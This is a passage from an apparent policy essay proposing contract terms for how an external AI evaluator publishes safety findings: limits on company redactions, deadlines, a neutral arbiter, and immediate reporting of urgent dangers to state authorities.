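The company may ask to remove only trade secrets, private information about customers or employees, details that would help an attacker, and information that would help someone build a weapon. It may not remove a passage just because it is embarrassing or "commercially sensitive". One passage redacted from Anthropic's sabotage report contained no intellectual property. Under this rule, Anthropic would have needed a better reason for that redaction or would have had to leave the passage in.

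The company must give a written reason for each passage it objects to and explain what a rival or attacker could do with it. The reason must be specific enough for someone else to check, such as "This sentence reveals how we divide computing power between two projects," rather than just "This sentence is confidential." The company should also propose replacement wording, because a vaguer word will settle many disputes.

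The company could have ten working days to object to publication, and the evaluator five to reply. If the company misses its deadline, the evaluator may publish. An unrepaired security gap needs a longer deadline, and software researchers often allow 90 days before they publish a flaw. During that time, the evaluator should be free to report that a serious gap exists, without explaining how to exploit it.

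If the evaluator and the company still disagree, a neutral arbiter whom both accepted before the work began should decide the appeal within ten working days. The whole process would then take at most 25 working days. The evaluator could publish the undisputed parts of the report in the meantime, so the company would gain little by disputing everything. The arbiter should also publish how many cuts the company requested and how many it won, so that a company that lost most of its disputes would face pressure to explain why.

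An arbiter will sometimes be wrong, and a mistake in the evaluator's favour is harder to correct, because the company can't recover a published secret. The arbiter could therefore reasonably resolve close cases about technical details in the company's favour. Doing the same for findings and their severity would be unreasonable, because a mistake in the company's favour could leave people exposed to a danger they don't know about.

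**A route to government.** Five weeks is far too long if a model is helping someone attack a hospital. State laws set shorter deadlines for the companies. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for most incidents and 24 hours for the most urgent.

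Those duties fall on the developer, not the evaluator. All three states also accept reports from the public, so an evaluator could submit one, but its NDA might forbid it. Martinez notes that confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures required by law but probably not voluntary ones, and an evaluator's report to the state would be voluntary. Federal whistleblower immunity may not protect the evaluator either if the danger involves no violation of law. The contract should therefore allow the evaluator to report an urgent danger to a named public authority immediately, in full, and without asking the company first.
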